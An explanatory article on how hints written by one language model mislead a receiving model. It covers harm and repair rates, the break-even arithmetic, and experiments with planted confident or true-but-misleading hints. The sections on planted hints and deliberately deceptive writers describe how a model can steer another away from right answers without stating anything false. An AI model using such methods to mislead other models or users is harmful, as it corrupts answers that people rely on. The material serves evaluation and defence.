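# How one model's misleading hints lower a stronger model's accuracy, and how to screen generated instructions

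## How one model advises another, and how harm is counted

A language model produces text in reply to a prompt. Other models now write much of what goes into that prompt, from advice on a single question to instruction files that stay in place across many tasks. A "hint" is any text that one model writes and that goes into another model's prompt to help it with a task. The "writer" is the model that produces the hint (called the adviser or teacher in some papers), and the "receiver" is the model that reads the hint and gives the answer (also called the target or student).

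One model's hints often help another, but they also turn some of its right answers into wrong ones. This can happen even when the model receiving the hints is the more capable of the two. Whether hints are worth using depends on whether they correct more answers than they make wrong.

### Why a small model would advise a large one

The main reason to let a weaker model advise a stronger one is limited access to the stronger model. Companies sell most of the strongest models as a service. The customer sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's behaviour) stay on the company's machines. A customer who wants better answers about tax returns cannot retrain such a model, but can change the prompt and train a small model with open weights to write part of it.

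In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to write advice, rewarding them when the advice led the receiver to a good final result. Training one writer directly against a frontier model would take about 32,000 calls to that model, which they estimated would cost thousands of dollars, so they trained with cheap receivers and then used the trained writer with an expensive one. A writer trained with GPT-4.1 mini raised GPT-5.2's score on tax calculations from 67.2% to 85.6%, although the test set had only 25 cases.

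In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) worked with models that answer questions about photographs. The model that writes the hints has four billion parameters and can run on a personal computer. Building its training data cost about $260 in calls to commercial models, and training took about 11 hours on one graphics processor. The hints are in ordinary English, so a person can read them before use, and the same hint can be given to a model from a different company.

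This approach assumes that a small model can give a large one useful advice. Hou and colleagues argue that it can, because warning a model about a likely mistake is easier than answering the question. They ran three commercial models on 17,056 training questions and had GPT-5 sort the errors into 12 types, such as miscounting or misreading a sign. When two of the models got the same question wrong, they made the same type of error 71–76% of the time. A small classifier also predicted the large model's errors using only the internal state of a four-billion-parameter model as it processed the question. Given one question that the large model would get wrong and one that it would get right, the classifier rated the first as more likely to fail about 80% of the time.

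Asawa and colleagues trained a model to advise GPT-4o mini on a standard set of mathematics problems and saw no significant gain. Their explanation is that the advising model could learn nothing from these problems that GPT-4o mini did not already know.

### Four arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the receiver gets the hint before it answers. In Hou and colleagues' method, the writer model takes the image, the question and the receiver's name, and produces a hint of one to three short items. At least one item instructs the receiver to distinguish between two plausible answers. In one example, a photograph shows three people sitting in a fire department vehicle, and the question is who they are. Without a hint, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, answered "firefighters". The hint suggested checking whether the people wore uniforms and helmets or summer clothes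 and sunglasses, and with it the model correctly answered "visitors". This arrangement saves computation because the receiver runs only once per question, but the writer has to predict the receiver's mistakes without seeing its answer.

The writer can also give advice after the receiver's first attempt, which the receiver then revises. Asawa and colleagues used this arrangement for the tax problems, where the writer learned better when it had an attempt to check. They also consider it a safeguard against harmful advice. It requires a second call to the receiver. In longer jobs, such as fixing software bugs, their writer commented after every five actions. They also tried letting the receiver decide when to ask for advice, but frontier models rarely did.

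Peers exchange messages without a fixed division of roles. In multi-agent debate, for example, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, so each is both writer and receiver. A peer's message often states an answer outright, which the hints of Hou and colleagues must not do, so the receiver can simply copy a wrong answer. Counting harm also takes more care, because the baseline has to be each model's answer before it has read anything from the others.

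Stored instructions differ from all of these because nobody writes them for a particular question. A context file, often named AGENTS.md, holds standing instructions about a code repository, and a coding agent (a model that edits and runs code by itself) reads it before each task. A skill file describes how to do one kind of task, and an agent loads it when it seems relevant. The same text goes into many prompts, so one bad line can do harm repeatedly. The text may also help one model and hurt another. When Hou and colleagues put their whole list of 12 error types before every question as a fixed checklist, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's accuracy rose from 82.88% to 85.15%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku's fell from 78.25% to 75.63%.

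### Four outcomes and two rates

The receiver answers each question once without a hint and once with one. Hou and colleagues call the four possible outcomes repair, no-op, harm and unrepaired, and also base the writer's training reward on them. The counts below are for Claude 4.5 Haiku on 1,145 multiple-choice questions about photographs, calculated from the percentages they report.

| | Right with the hint | Wrong with the hint |
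|---|---|---|
| Right without the hint | No-op: 842 | Harm: 54 |
| Wrong without the hint | Repair: 123 | Unrepaired: 126 |

A wrong answer that changes into a different wrong answer counts as unrepaired.

The receiver gets 896 of 1,145 questions right without a hint, so its base accuracy, B, is 78.25%. Of the 249 questions it gets wrong without a hint, it gets 123 right with one, so the repair rate, R, is 49.4%. Of the 896 questions it gets right without a hint, it gets 54 wrong with one, so the harm rate, H, is 6.03%.

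These three numbers fix the effect on accuracy. A share B of the questions starts out right, and the hints spoil a fraction H of it. A share 1 − B starts out wrong, and the hints mend a fraction R of that. Accuracy with hints is therefore B(1 − H) + (1 − B)R, and subtracting B leaves the formula that Hou and colleagues give:

change in accuracy = (1 − B)R − BH

For Claude 4.5 Haiku the first term is 0.2175 × 0.494, or 10.7 points gained, and the second is 0.7825 × 0.0603, or 4.7 points lost. The net gain is 6.0 points. (It has nearly the same digits as the harm rate by coincidence.)

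Hints break even when the two terms are equal, which happens when

H/R = (1 − B)/B

The right-hand side is the ratio of wrong answers to right ones before any hint. For Claude 4.5 Haiku this ratio is 0.278, so at a repair rate of 49.4%, the hints would raise overall accuracy as long as the harm rate stayed below 13.7%.

Suppose a receiver has a base accuracy of 95% and a repair rate of 30%. Out of 1,000 questions, it gets 50 wrong, and hints correct 15 of them. Hints could also make any of the other 950 answers wrong. Since 15 out of 950 is about 1.6%, any harm rate above that lowers overall accuracy. At the 6.03% harm rate measured on Claude 4.5 Haiku, this receiver would lose 57 right answers and gain 15, so its accuracy would fall by more than four percentage points.

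| Base accuracy B | Break-even ratio H/R | Highest harm rate that hints can have at R = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 30% |
| 80% | 0.25 | 7.5% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 3.3% |
| 95% | 0.053 | 1.6% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.3% |

So a stronger receiver can tolerate less harm, because it has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct. This holds even if strong receivers are no easier to mislead than weak ones, which would have to be measured. Hou and colleagues tested 17 pairings of a receiver with a set of questions and found smaller gains where base accuracy was high. Hints added an average of 0.98 points in the four pairings with a base accuracy of at least 85%, and 6.17 points in the other 13. When Hou and colleagues divided each gain by the room left for improvement, they found no significant relation to base accuracy. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) also reports that correct hints help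 most where base accuracy is low.

The repair rate alone can mislead, because advice can also spoil right answers. Hou and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, criticise Claude 4.5 Haiku's first answers to 628 questions about real-world scenes. The criticism repaired 49.15% of the errors but spoiled 32.23% of the right answers, so accuracy fell from 62.74% to 60.83%. The small writer's hints repaired 31.20% of the errors and spoiled 8.38% of the right answers, raising accuracy to 69.11%.

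*Lie to Me* (2026) counts every switch to the hinted option, whether or not the first answer was right, so its averages of 20.2% to 44.6% across 12 models are not harm rates and cannot go into the formula. A low harm rate also does not necessarily mean that a receiver resists bad hints well. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) treats a flip as depending on how strong a suggestion's push is relative to the original answer's lead over the suggested one. A model may flip less simply because it started with a bigger lead, so the study compares suggestions on questions where the lead is about equal.

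### The same prompt, asked twice

A model can answer the same prompt differently the second time, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Everything so far has assumed instead that when an answer changes, the hint changed it. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested three commercial models by giving them the same multiple-choice questions twice, in identical form. GPT-6.1 Sol changed its answer on 1.7% of them, GPT-5.6 Terra on 6.2% and GPT-6 Luna on 16.8%. The paper mainly studied the order of the answer options. Reordering them changed 6.7% of GPT-5.6 Terra's answers, which is weak evidence of sensitivity to order because 6.2% changed when the questions were simply repeated.

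Chance flips can make a hint with no effect appear to cause both harm and repair. Suppose that a receiver has a base accuracy of 95%, and that one question in 100 goes from right to wrong on a second asking. Accuracy is the same both times, on average, so about one question in 100 must also go from wrong to right. The apparent harm rate is then 1 in 95, or 1.1%, and the apparent repair rate is 1 in 5, or 20%. Chance flips always satisfy the break-even condition on average, so they do not bias the change in accuracy. They do inflate both rates, and they greatly inflate the repair rate for a strong receiver.

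The remedy is to run the receiver again without a hint and count the "repairs" and "harms" between the two unhinted runs. Only the excess over those counts can be attributed to the hint. Another comparison by Hou and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many harms occur without hints. When they gave Claude 4.5 Haiku no hint but told it to think step by step, 4.69% of its right answers became wrong, compared with 6.03% with hints. This is not a clean control, because the prompt changed, but it suggests that a good part of the 6.03% has little to do with the hints' content. Hou and colleagues also read 40 harmed answers. In some of them, the hint pointed to the right evidence but the receiver still switched to a wrong answer, which they attributed to the model's limits or to unstable responses.

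Running each question three times reduces the problem. For their training questions, Hou and colleagues asked each receiver three times without a hint, and kept a question only if the answers were all right or all wrong. If the receiver gets a question right half the time, it has a one-in-two chance of answering correctly on a single run, but only a one-in-eight chance of doing so on all three. The filter is less effective when answers vary less. A question that the receiver gets right nine times in ten passes 73% of the time, and the receiver will still miss it on one later run in ten even without a hint, so an unhinted rerun is still needed after filtering.

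The hinted answers vary too. Asawa and colleagues note that a single answer is a noisy measure of how good the advice was. Averaging several answers would help, but they found this too expensive in training. *HintMR* (2026) repeated every condition eight times on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. On the 2025 problems, mean accuracy was 9.17% without hints and 8.34% with hints from GPT-5.2. Each figure has a standard error of more than one point, so the difference is not evidence of a real loss. With hints from a small model, accuracy was zero in all eight runs, which is hard to explain by chance.

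### Honest mistakes, planted hints and deception

An answer made wrong by a hint counts the same whatever the reason for the hint, but that reason considerably affects what we can conclude from the wrong answer.

An honest mistake is a misleading hint from a writer that was trained and instructed to help. Hou and colleagues measured the harm from this kind of hint. In the most common pattern among the 40 cases they read, the hint directed the receiver to a prominent object that was irrelevant to the question. Harm rates from honest mistakes estimate the harm that users of such a system would encounter.

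A planted hint is one that experimenters make wrong on purpose, to measure how easily it misleads a receiver. In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a model the correct answer and told it to write a plausible but wrong suggestion, which they added to the task as if it came from the user. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, five models had harm rates of 18.2% to 26.9%. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) planted hints towards wrong answers to medical questions, and three commercial models switched to the hinted answer in 72% to 82% of cases.

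Such figures describe what a receiver does when a hint is wrong, but not how often a writer's hints are wrong. If 5% of a writer's hints mislead on questions the receiver would otherwise get right, and the receiver follows three quarters of those hints, the harm rate from them is 3.75%. Using 75% in the accuracy formula would greatly overstate the harm.

Chance flips also affect these experiments. In Wu and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4.8 failed 24.9% of the exam questions it had previously solved, yet its score fell only from 45.5% to 41.6%. By the accuracy formula, it must have correctly answered about 14% of the questions it had previously failed, despite hints designed to mislead it. A wrong suggestion may occasionally prompt useful reasoning, but chance probably accounts for much of this gain. If chance accounts for all of it, chance alone would also have produced a harm rate of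 about 16%.

A hint is deliberately deceptive if the model that wrote it has a goal that the receiver's error serves and worded the hint for that purpose. Planted hints do not establish this, because the model that wrote the false suggestions for Wu and colleagues was following instructions, and the intent was the experimenters'. A high harm rate does not establish it either, because a writer that misreads photographs often enough will also produce one. Evidence of deception would have to show that the writer had the right answer available, was not instructed to mislead, and still steered the receiver away from that answer.

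## Measured losses when a weaker model advises a stronger one

To measure how much accuracy a system loses when a weaker model writes advice meant to help, experimenters have to use the advice as the model wrote it instead of planting hints. In these experiments, the losses range from a fraction of a percentage point to almost 13 points, and in many cases there is no loss.

"Weaker" usually means smaller or cheaper, which is only a rough guide to how two models compare on a particular task. On one set of tax problems, Asawa and colleagues measured 64.8% accuracy for GPT-4.1 mini and only 31.2% for GPT-5, a newer and generally more capable model, and they had no clear explanation for the gap. The relevant comparison is between the scores that the model writing the hints and the model receiving them would get on the same questions.

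### Tax problems

The largest loss comes from the same tax problems, before Asawa and colleagues trained the writer. In each problem, the receiver gets a person's tax profile and the complete filing instructions, and must calculate the amount owed or refunded. They used the 100 problems in the benchmark's easiest level and kept 25 of them for testing. GPT-4.1 mini answered each problem, an untrained writer commented on the answer, and GPT-4.1 mini then revised it. Its accuracy fell from 64.8% alone to 52.0% with the comments.

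The advice in these experiments came from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. Asawa and colleagues describe their general setup as weaker advisers helping stronger students, although they chose stronger models for the tax problems than for their other tasks.

If the comments corrected no wrong answers, they must have made about 20% of the right answers wrong (12.8 of every 64.8), which is the lowest harm rate the accuracy formula allows. If they corrected one wrong answer in five, the harm rate must have been about 31%. Both figures are several times the 6.03% that Hou and colleagues measured for Claude 4.5 Haiku with a trained writer.

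An accuracy of 64.8% on 25 problems would mean 16.2 right answers, so the figure must be an average over several runs. The tax accuracies that Asawa and colleagues report are all multiples of 0.8%, which is what five runs over 25 problems would produce. If there were five runs, GPT-4.1 mini gave 81 right answers out of 125 alone and 65 with the comments, a loss of about three problems out of 25. Repeating the runs reduces the effect of random variation between them, but another 25 tax returns could still give a noticeably different figure.

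Asawa and colleagues attribute the loss to a low-quality revision prompt and connect it with earlier work on "overthinking", in which models do worse after deliberating for too long. They also tried GEPA, a program that searches for a better fixed prompt by having a model reflect on earlier attempts. The resulting prompt raised accuracy to 58.4%, recovering half of the loss.

Asking a model to revise its answers can lower its accuracy even when no other model gives advice. When Hou and colleagues asked Claude 4.5 Haiku to criticise and correct its own answers about photographs, it changed 8.9% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 30.5% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy fell from 78.25% to 77.90%. Two other small models became more accurate with the same procedure, and changed only 1.6% and 2.3% of their right answers to wrong ones. The baselines for the tax problems do not include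 GPT-4.1 mini revising its answers without comments, so it is unclear how much of the 12.8-point loss came from bad advice and how much from revision itself.

### Software issues

Asawa and colleagues found that advice meant to make a coding agent faster can also lower its success rate. The agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash, fixed issues in Tenacity, a Python library for retrying failed operations. Alone, it resolved 61.2% of 49 test issues and took 19.1 steps on average. With advice from an untrained writer whose instructions asked for efficiency, it took only 13.7 steps but resolved 52.6% of the issues, or about four fewer.

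Putting the request for efficiency directly into the agent's prompt made no measurable difference to either number, so the advice changed the agent's behaviour in a way that the request alone did not.

One example of such advice concerned a property that should have returned statistics but also returned an unexpected entry. The untrained writer named the classes to open, suggested setting the attribute to an empty dictionary or to nothing, and supplied sample code for the fix. After training, the writer gave only a search command to find where the code used the word "statistics". The example suggests how advice could reduce both the number of steps and the number of successful fixes, since an agent that accepts a wrong guess skips the search that would have led it to the fault. It does not prove that early guesses at a fix caused the failures.

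The advice lowered the agent's steps per resolved issue from about 31 to 26, which may matter more to some users than the drop in resolve rate. A user who needs as many bugs fixed as possible would still be worse off. Training the advice writer preserved most of the saving in steps and brought the resolve rate back to 61.2%.

### Untrained hints about photographs

Hou and colleagues also tested hints from an untrained writer, which did almost no damage. Before training Qwen3-VL-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, they told it to write a hint for each of the 1,145 test questions without seeing the right answer. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 1.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and fell from 84.37% to 84.19% for GPT-5 Nano.

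That fall amounts to two questions. Based on the reported rates, the hints corrected 48 of GPT-5 Nano's wrong answers and made 50 of its right answers wrong. Telling GPT-5 Nano to think step by step, without any hint, lowered its accuracy more than the hints did, to 82.79%.

In 72 of the 1,145 hints, the untrained writer clearly favoured one of the answer options, despite an instruction not to reveal an answer. The favoured option was the writer's own guess, so a receiver that followed it would have been relying on the smaller model's judgement.

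Several differences could explain why untrained advice lowered accuracy by 12.8 points on tax problems but hardly at all on photographs. The tax writer commented on a finished answer, while the photograph writer gave its hint beforehand. A tax return is a chain of calculations, so a wrong comment on any step can change the final amount. The photograph hints were mostly about what to look at, and the receiver could check them against the image. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time with the same pair of models.

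### A trained writer with larger receivers

Hou and colleagues then used the trained version of their small writer with five models whose errors were not used in its training. Three of them are larger relatives of the models used in training, and each received the hints written for its smaller relative. For example, Claude 4.5 Opus received hints written for Claude 4.5 Haiku, so the hints covered Haiku's likely mistakes.

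The counts in this table are calculated from the percentages Hou and colleagues report for 1,145 questions. The last column shows how many right answers each receiver lost when its prompt contained an instruction to think step by step but no hint.

| Receiver | Accuracy without hints | Accuracy with hints | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Spoiled by a step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
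| Claude 4.5 Opus | 91.00% | 91.62% | 39 of 103 | 32 of 1,042 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.88% | 92.05% | 26 of 93 | 24 of 1,052 | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.22% | 91.09% | 34 of 112 | 24 of 1,033 | 24 |
| Grok 4 Fast Reasoning | 85.33% | 87.60% | 73 of 168 | 47 of 977 | 17 |
| Nova Pro | 83.76% | 84.98% | 81 of 186 | 67 of 959 | 27 |

No receiver lost accuracy overall, but the three larger relatives gained very little. Claude 4.5 Opus has a base accuracy of 91.0%. Its repair rate of 37.9% adds 3.4 points (9.0% × 37.9%) and its harm rate of 3.07% removes 2.8 points (91.0% × 3.07%), for a net gain of 0.6 points, or seven questions.

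The hints repaired a larger share of Claude 4.5 Opus's errors than of the other two large models' errors. But Opus made so few errors that its break-even harm rate, above which the hints lower overall accuracy, is only 3.7%. The 95% confidence interval for its measured harm rate is 2.0% to 4.2%, so these results do not rule out a small loss. The harm rate was 2.28% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a break-even rate of 2.5%, and 2.32% for GPT-5.2, with a break-even rate of 3.3%.

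Across the three larger relatives, the hints repaired 99 answers and harmed 80. Gaps of this size can easily arise by chance. If each of the 71 answers that changed for Claude 4.5 Opus had been equally likely to improve or get worse, a gap of seven or more would be common. Of the five receivers, only Grok 4 Fast Reasoning had a gap that chance is unlikely to explain, with 73 answers repaired and 47 harmed.

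Comparing the hints with the step-by-step prompt gives some idea of how many right answers the models lost because of the hints. GPT-5.2 lost 24 right answers with each, so its harm rate is not evidence that the hints misled it. Claude 4.5 Opus lost about twice as many with hints as with the step-by-step prompt, and Grok and Nova Pro lost more than twice as many, which suggests that the hints misled these models on some questions.

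Hou and colleagues also checked whether strong receivers are easier to mislead. Their 17 pairings of a receiver with a question set gave no sign that this writer misled strong receivers more often. Harm rates tended to be lower where base accuracy was higher (correlation −0.42), and repair rates tended to be higher (+0.41), but neither relationship was statistically significant.

The choice of question set had a much clearer effect. Claude 4.5 Haiku's harm rate was 1.20% on Visual7W, which asks about everyday photographs, and 16.00% on VCR, which asks about stills from films. Both tests used the same writer and receiver, and the writer had trained on neither set. On VCR, the hints made about 493 right answers wrong but corrected about 660 wrong ones, so accuracy still rose from 61.64% to 64.98%. At the same harm and repair rates, any receiver with a base accuracy above about 68% would have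 lost accuracy. A harm rate measured on one kind of question is therefore a poor guide to another kind, especially for a receiver that already answers most questions correctly.

### How the hints went wrong

Hou and colleagues sorted the 40 harmed answers that they read into three patterns.

Most often, the hint directed the receiver to something prominent in the foreground that was irrelevant to the question. Such a hint can be entirely true and still lower accuracy, because it draws attention away from the evidence the receiver had used successfully before.

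In the next most common pattern, the hint pointed to the right evidence, but the receiver still changed to a wrong answer. A better hint might not have prevented these losses, and some would probably have occurred on a second run without any hint.

In the least common pattern, invention, the hint mentioned details that the image did not confirm and the question did not require, and the receiver looked for them. Hou and colleagues rank the three patterns by frequency but give no counts. The cases also come from their trained writer, so an untrained one might invent details more often.

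Asawa and colleagues give two examples of an untrained advisor model making up advice. It had to advise GPT-4o mini on writing a book or film review for a named person, and neither model knew what length that person preferred. For a person who wanted ten words, the advisor claimed that he enjoyed detailed reviews and recommended 500–600 words. For another, who wanted 1,000 words, it recommended three to four sentences. The advisor had been instructed to keep its own advice to three or four sentences, so it may have confused the two lengths. GPT-4o mini had no way to check these claims, whereas a model that receives a hint about a photograph can compare the hint with the photograph.

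Hints can also be wrong in ways that the outcome does not reveal. One question asks what a man is riding in a photograph where he sits on a red farm vehicle behind a cow. GPT-5 Nano first answered "bike". It was then given a hint to distinguish a tractor from a bike, with handlebars and two wheels listed as signs of a bike. GPT-5 Nano changed its answer to "tractor", which was correct, but gave the handlebars as a reason. This counts as a repair even though the model's stated reason contradicts the hint. Some repairs, like some harms, may come from the change in the prompt rather than the content of the hint.

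### Voting with weak peers and reading their answers

When models exchange answers, the group can lose accuracy because weaker members outvote a stronger one or because the stronger one changes its answer after reading theirs.

Majority voting can lower accuracy even when no model reads another's output. Suppose one model is right on 80% of questions, two others are each right on 50%, and their errors are independent. At least two of the three are right on 65% of questions, so the vote is 15 points less accurate than the best model.

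*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports the further effect of models reading each other's answers. It tested debates among GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using 100 questions and five random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in a run). In a group of one GPT-4o-mini and two copies of the weaker Mistral-7B, accuracy on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, fell from 65.8% before the exchange to 58.8% after it. This 7-point loss is in addition to any accuracy the group had already lost through voting.

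A loss of that size means the exchange changed at least 10.6% of the group's initially correct answers to wrong ones, and more if it also corrected some wrong answers. Random answer changes are a poor explanation for the loss, because on average they leave accuracy unchanged.

The sample is small, however, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. If the five runs used different questions, each accuracy is based on 500 answers and has a standard error of about two points. If the two measurements are also treated as independent, their difference has a standard error of about three points, and the 7-point loss is a little more than twice that. If every run used the same 100 questions, the uncertainty about accuracy on other exam questions is larger.

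In the same paper, a prompt offering the models a payoff for correct answers did not reduce the number of flips away from right answers.

*SLMJury* (2026) reports a smaller loss. Qwen3-4B scored 87.81% alone, while a debate between it and two weaker models scored 84.52%. The 3.3-point loss combines the effects of voting and of reading the other models' answers, so it does not show that Qwen3-4B changed its own answers. Someone with access to the strongest model in a group should compare the debate with that model's answers alone, because a debate can improve on the group's first vote and still score below its best member.

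These debates used small models, and the models in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* date from 2023 and 2024, so the losses may differ in size for current models. Newer models still change right answers in response to planted hints, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. Ok and colleagues found that newer models also change some answers when a question is repeated, so a debate experiment with these models would need a comparison in which each model answers again without seeing its peers' answers.

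### Where weaker writers helped or did no harm

Advice from untrained models made little difference to translation. Asawa and colleagues had GPT-4o mini translate 50 test passages into English from Kalamang, a language with very little written material. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how closely its character sequences matched a reference translation. GPT-4o mini scored 33.1 alone and 33.2 with advice from an untrained Qwen model. In a separate test, advice from an untrained Llama 3.1 8B lowered the score from 33.2 to 32.6. Both models gave useful advice after training.

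Irrelevant advice also did no measurable harm. Asawa and colleagues took writers trained to give advice on the length of reviews or the style of worked solutions, and had them advise GPT-4o mini on a standard set of mathematics problems. Its accuracy stayed essentially the same. A writer trained on review length also did not lower GPT-5 mini's results on mathematics, translation or predicting the output of code. Asawa and colleagues had expected stronger receivers to ignore such advice and thought that weaker ones might give it too much weight. We can infer little from these results about how well receivers resist advice that is relevant but wrong, because advice about review length is easy to recognise as irrelevant to a mathematics problem, while a mistaken comment on a tax calculation looks like the help that the receiver needs.

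Small trained writers have also produced gains on other tasks. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) used a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to advise another model on BIRD, a benchmark for writing database queries. Three versions of the writer, saved at different points in training, raised accuracy on the validation questions by 1.1, 3.5 and 2.8 points. The experimenters chose the best version using these results, so 3.5 points probably overstates the gain on new questions.

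*AdviSD* (2026) shows almost no difference in a small comparison with a more recent receiver, Gemini 3.7 Flash. The writer, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, had received only ten training updates, and the tasks required the receiver to call software tools over several turns. The receiver passed 15 of 16 tasks with advice and 14 without. Under a stricter check that added a test for irrelevance, it passed 10 with advice and 11 without. The experimenters ran each task only once per condition. They had picked the tasks from long interactions in which their method had already succeeded, which should have favoured the advice, and they warn that the sample does not estimate overall accuracy. In one task, advice cut tool calls from 14 to nine, but the run was no faster because the writer also needed time.

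## Why the receiving model follows a misleading hint

To study why a receiving model gives up a right answer, experimenters show it wrong hints or wrong answers from invented peers, and change one feature at a time, such as the wording or the supposed author. The results measure how easily such text changes the model's answers, not how often a real writer's hints mislead it.

### Confident but wrong suggestions

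Wu and colleagues found that a short, confident suggestion of a wrong approach can nearly halve an agent's score on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks, such as configuring a server, that an agent completes by typing commands into a computer. The model that wrote each suggestion saw the correct solution and the tests that check the work. It had to propose a wrong approach in at most two sentences, start with "I think", and avoid words such as "maybe".

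The scores and relative drops below are the reported ones, and the last two columns are calculated from the reported percentages. (The figures for Claude and GPT fit 81 tasks, although the paper lists 89 for every model.)

| Receiver | Score without suggestion | Score with suggestion | Relative drop | Solved tasks that then failed | Failed tasks that then succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.4% | 36.0% | 46.7% | 30 of 60 | 2 of 29 |
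| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 68.5% | 44.9% | 34.4% | 25 of 61 | 4 of 28 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 67.4% | 53.9% | 20.0% | 15 of 60 | 3 of 29 |
| GPT 5.5 | 76.5% | 58.0% | 24.2% | 17 of 62 | 2 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.9% | 61.7% | 9.1% | 14 of 55 | 9 of 26 |

Wu and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.8 as generally the most resistant of the five models, but on this benchmark it lost about the same share of its solved tasks as GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Its score fell less because it also solved nine tasks that it had failed before. Some of these gains, and some of its 14 losses, may be due to chance. Each Gemini model wrote its own suggestions, while Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote those for Claude and GPT, so some of the differences between receivers may also reflect how persuasive the bad advice was.

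On Humanity's Last Exam, each model wrote a one-sentence suggestion that pointed towards a wrong line of thought without naming an answer. The losses were smaller:

| Receiver | Score without suggestion | Score with suggestion | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.8% | 41.5% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 43.6% | 38.5% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 51.8% | 48.5% | 6.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 45.4% | 38.2% | 15.9% |
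| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.5% | 41.6% | 8.7% |

These relative drops are well below the harm rates of 18.2% to 26.9% for the same questions. Dividing the accuracy formula by base accuracy shows how the two are related:

relative drop = H − R(1 − B)/B

If every repair is a chance flip, the second term is the part of the harm rate due to chance, and the relative drop roughly estimates the part due to the suggestion. For GPT 5.5, the harm rate of 26.9% would then include about 11 percentage points from chance and 16 from the suggestion.

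Wu and colleagues also checked that the losses came from the content of the suggestions and not just from the longer prompt. They quoted the suggestion in the agent's instructions, called it a deliberate distraction and told the agent to ignore it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on Terminal-Bench recovered from 36.0% to 65.2%, close to its original 67.4%.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the same treatment raised the three Gemini models' scores by 5.5 to 6.2 points compared with no suggestion. Wu and colleagues think it steered the models away from wrong lines of reasoning. It may also have leaked information, because the writer had the right answer and had to point away from it. A receiver with this information can rule out some answers.

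A judge model then read the agents' written reasoning and sorted the passages in which they went along with a suggestion by type. The most common type, in which the agent accepted the suggestion as fact without examining it, made up 53.5% of these passages for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 89.3% for GPT 5.5. Appeals to the user's authority made up less than 10% for every model. In failed runs, the agent usually began complying early, and the runs were about as long as those without a suggestion. This is consistent with the agent adopting the suggestion early and never looking for a reason to abandon it.

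### True statements that mislead

A planted hint, like some of the photograph hints, can mislead without being false. For *TruthTrap*, Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about Iran and gave each one a true but misleading hint, checked against Wikipedia. One question is which country the writer Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh's first wife came from. The answer is Switzerland, but the hint is that he married a German student in 1931. She was his second wife, and Germany is one of the options.

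Across nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, average accuracy on the English questions fell from 48.3% to 22.8%. The paper reports this as a 25% drop, meaning 25 percentage points, but the models lost about half of their right answers. Their harm rate must have averaged at least 53%, and more if the hints also corrected some wrong answers. The share of answers matching the hinted option rose from 22.7% to 67.1%. The Farsi results are similar, although GPT-4o's printed Farsi baseline repeats its English results with hints, which looks like a copying error.

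The test format probably increased the losses. The models could return only an option number, so they had no room to work through the question, and the prompt introduced the hint as "Here is a piece of information". When the same words introduced a true explanation that contained the answer, average accuracy rose to 96.8%. Relying on the supplied text therefore helped the models greatly when it was relevant, but the prompt did not indicate when it wasn't.

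Fact-checking would not have filtered out these hints, since they were all true. A writer that misleads on purpose could use the same method and never make a false statement. The models were also poor judges of the facts. When Shafiei and colleagues showed them the English hints alone and asked whether each was true, the models answered "true" 45% of the time, "uncertain" 42% and "false" 12%.

Doubting a hint did not stop a model from using it. On the English questions, adding the hint changed 50.4% of answers where the model had called the hint uncertain, and 37.6% where it had called it true. A model that cannot judge a hint probably knows little about the subject, so its own answer is easier to change.

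### Wrong answers that take work to check

The form of a wrong answer also matters. *Unspoken Hints* tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash on difficult grade-school word problems from GSM-Hard and more advanced mathematics from MATH-500. The models received a hint that a respected professor had given "the definitive answer". This answer was wrong, and was written either as a plain number or as an arithmetic expression that the model had to evaluate.

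| Receiver and problems | No hint | Wrong number | Expression with two operations | Expression with four operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GSM-Hard | 67.7% | 72.7% | 52.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2 Flash, GSM-Hard | 68.0% | 44.9% | 31.3% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o, MATH-500 | 78.6% | 75.5% | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 2 Flash, MATH-500 | 92.5% | 87.7% | 82.2% | 84.2% |

On GSM-Hard, GPT-4o resisted hints that gave a plain wrong number, but it lost more than a third of its accuracy (28 points) when the same kind of number was written as an expression with four operations. Each accuracy figure comes from about 100 problems and has a standard error of about five points, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

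GPT-4o never mentioned the plain wrong number in its reasoning, but it mentioned the two-operation expression in 21% of replies and the four-operation one in 39%, possibly because an expression looks like part of the calculation, whereas a plain number leaves the model to do its own. A model that evaluates the expression may treat the result as its own work. GPT-4o did not show this pattern on MATH-500, so a more complex wrong hint is not always more harmful.

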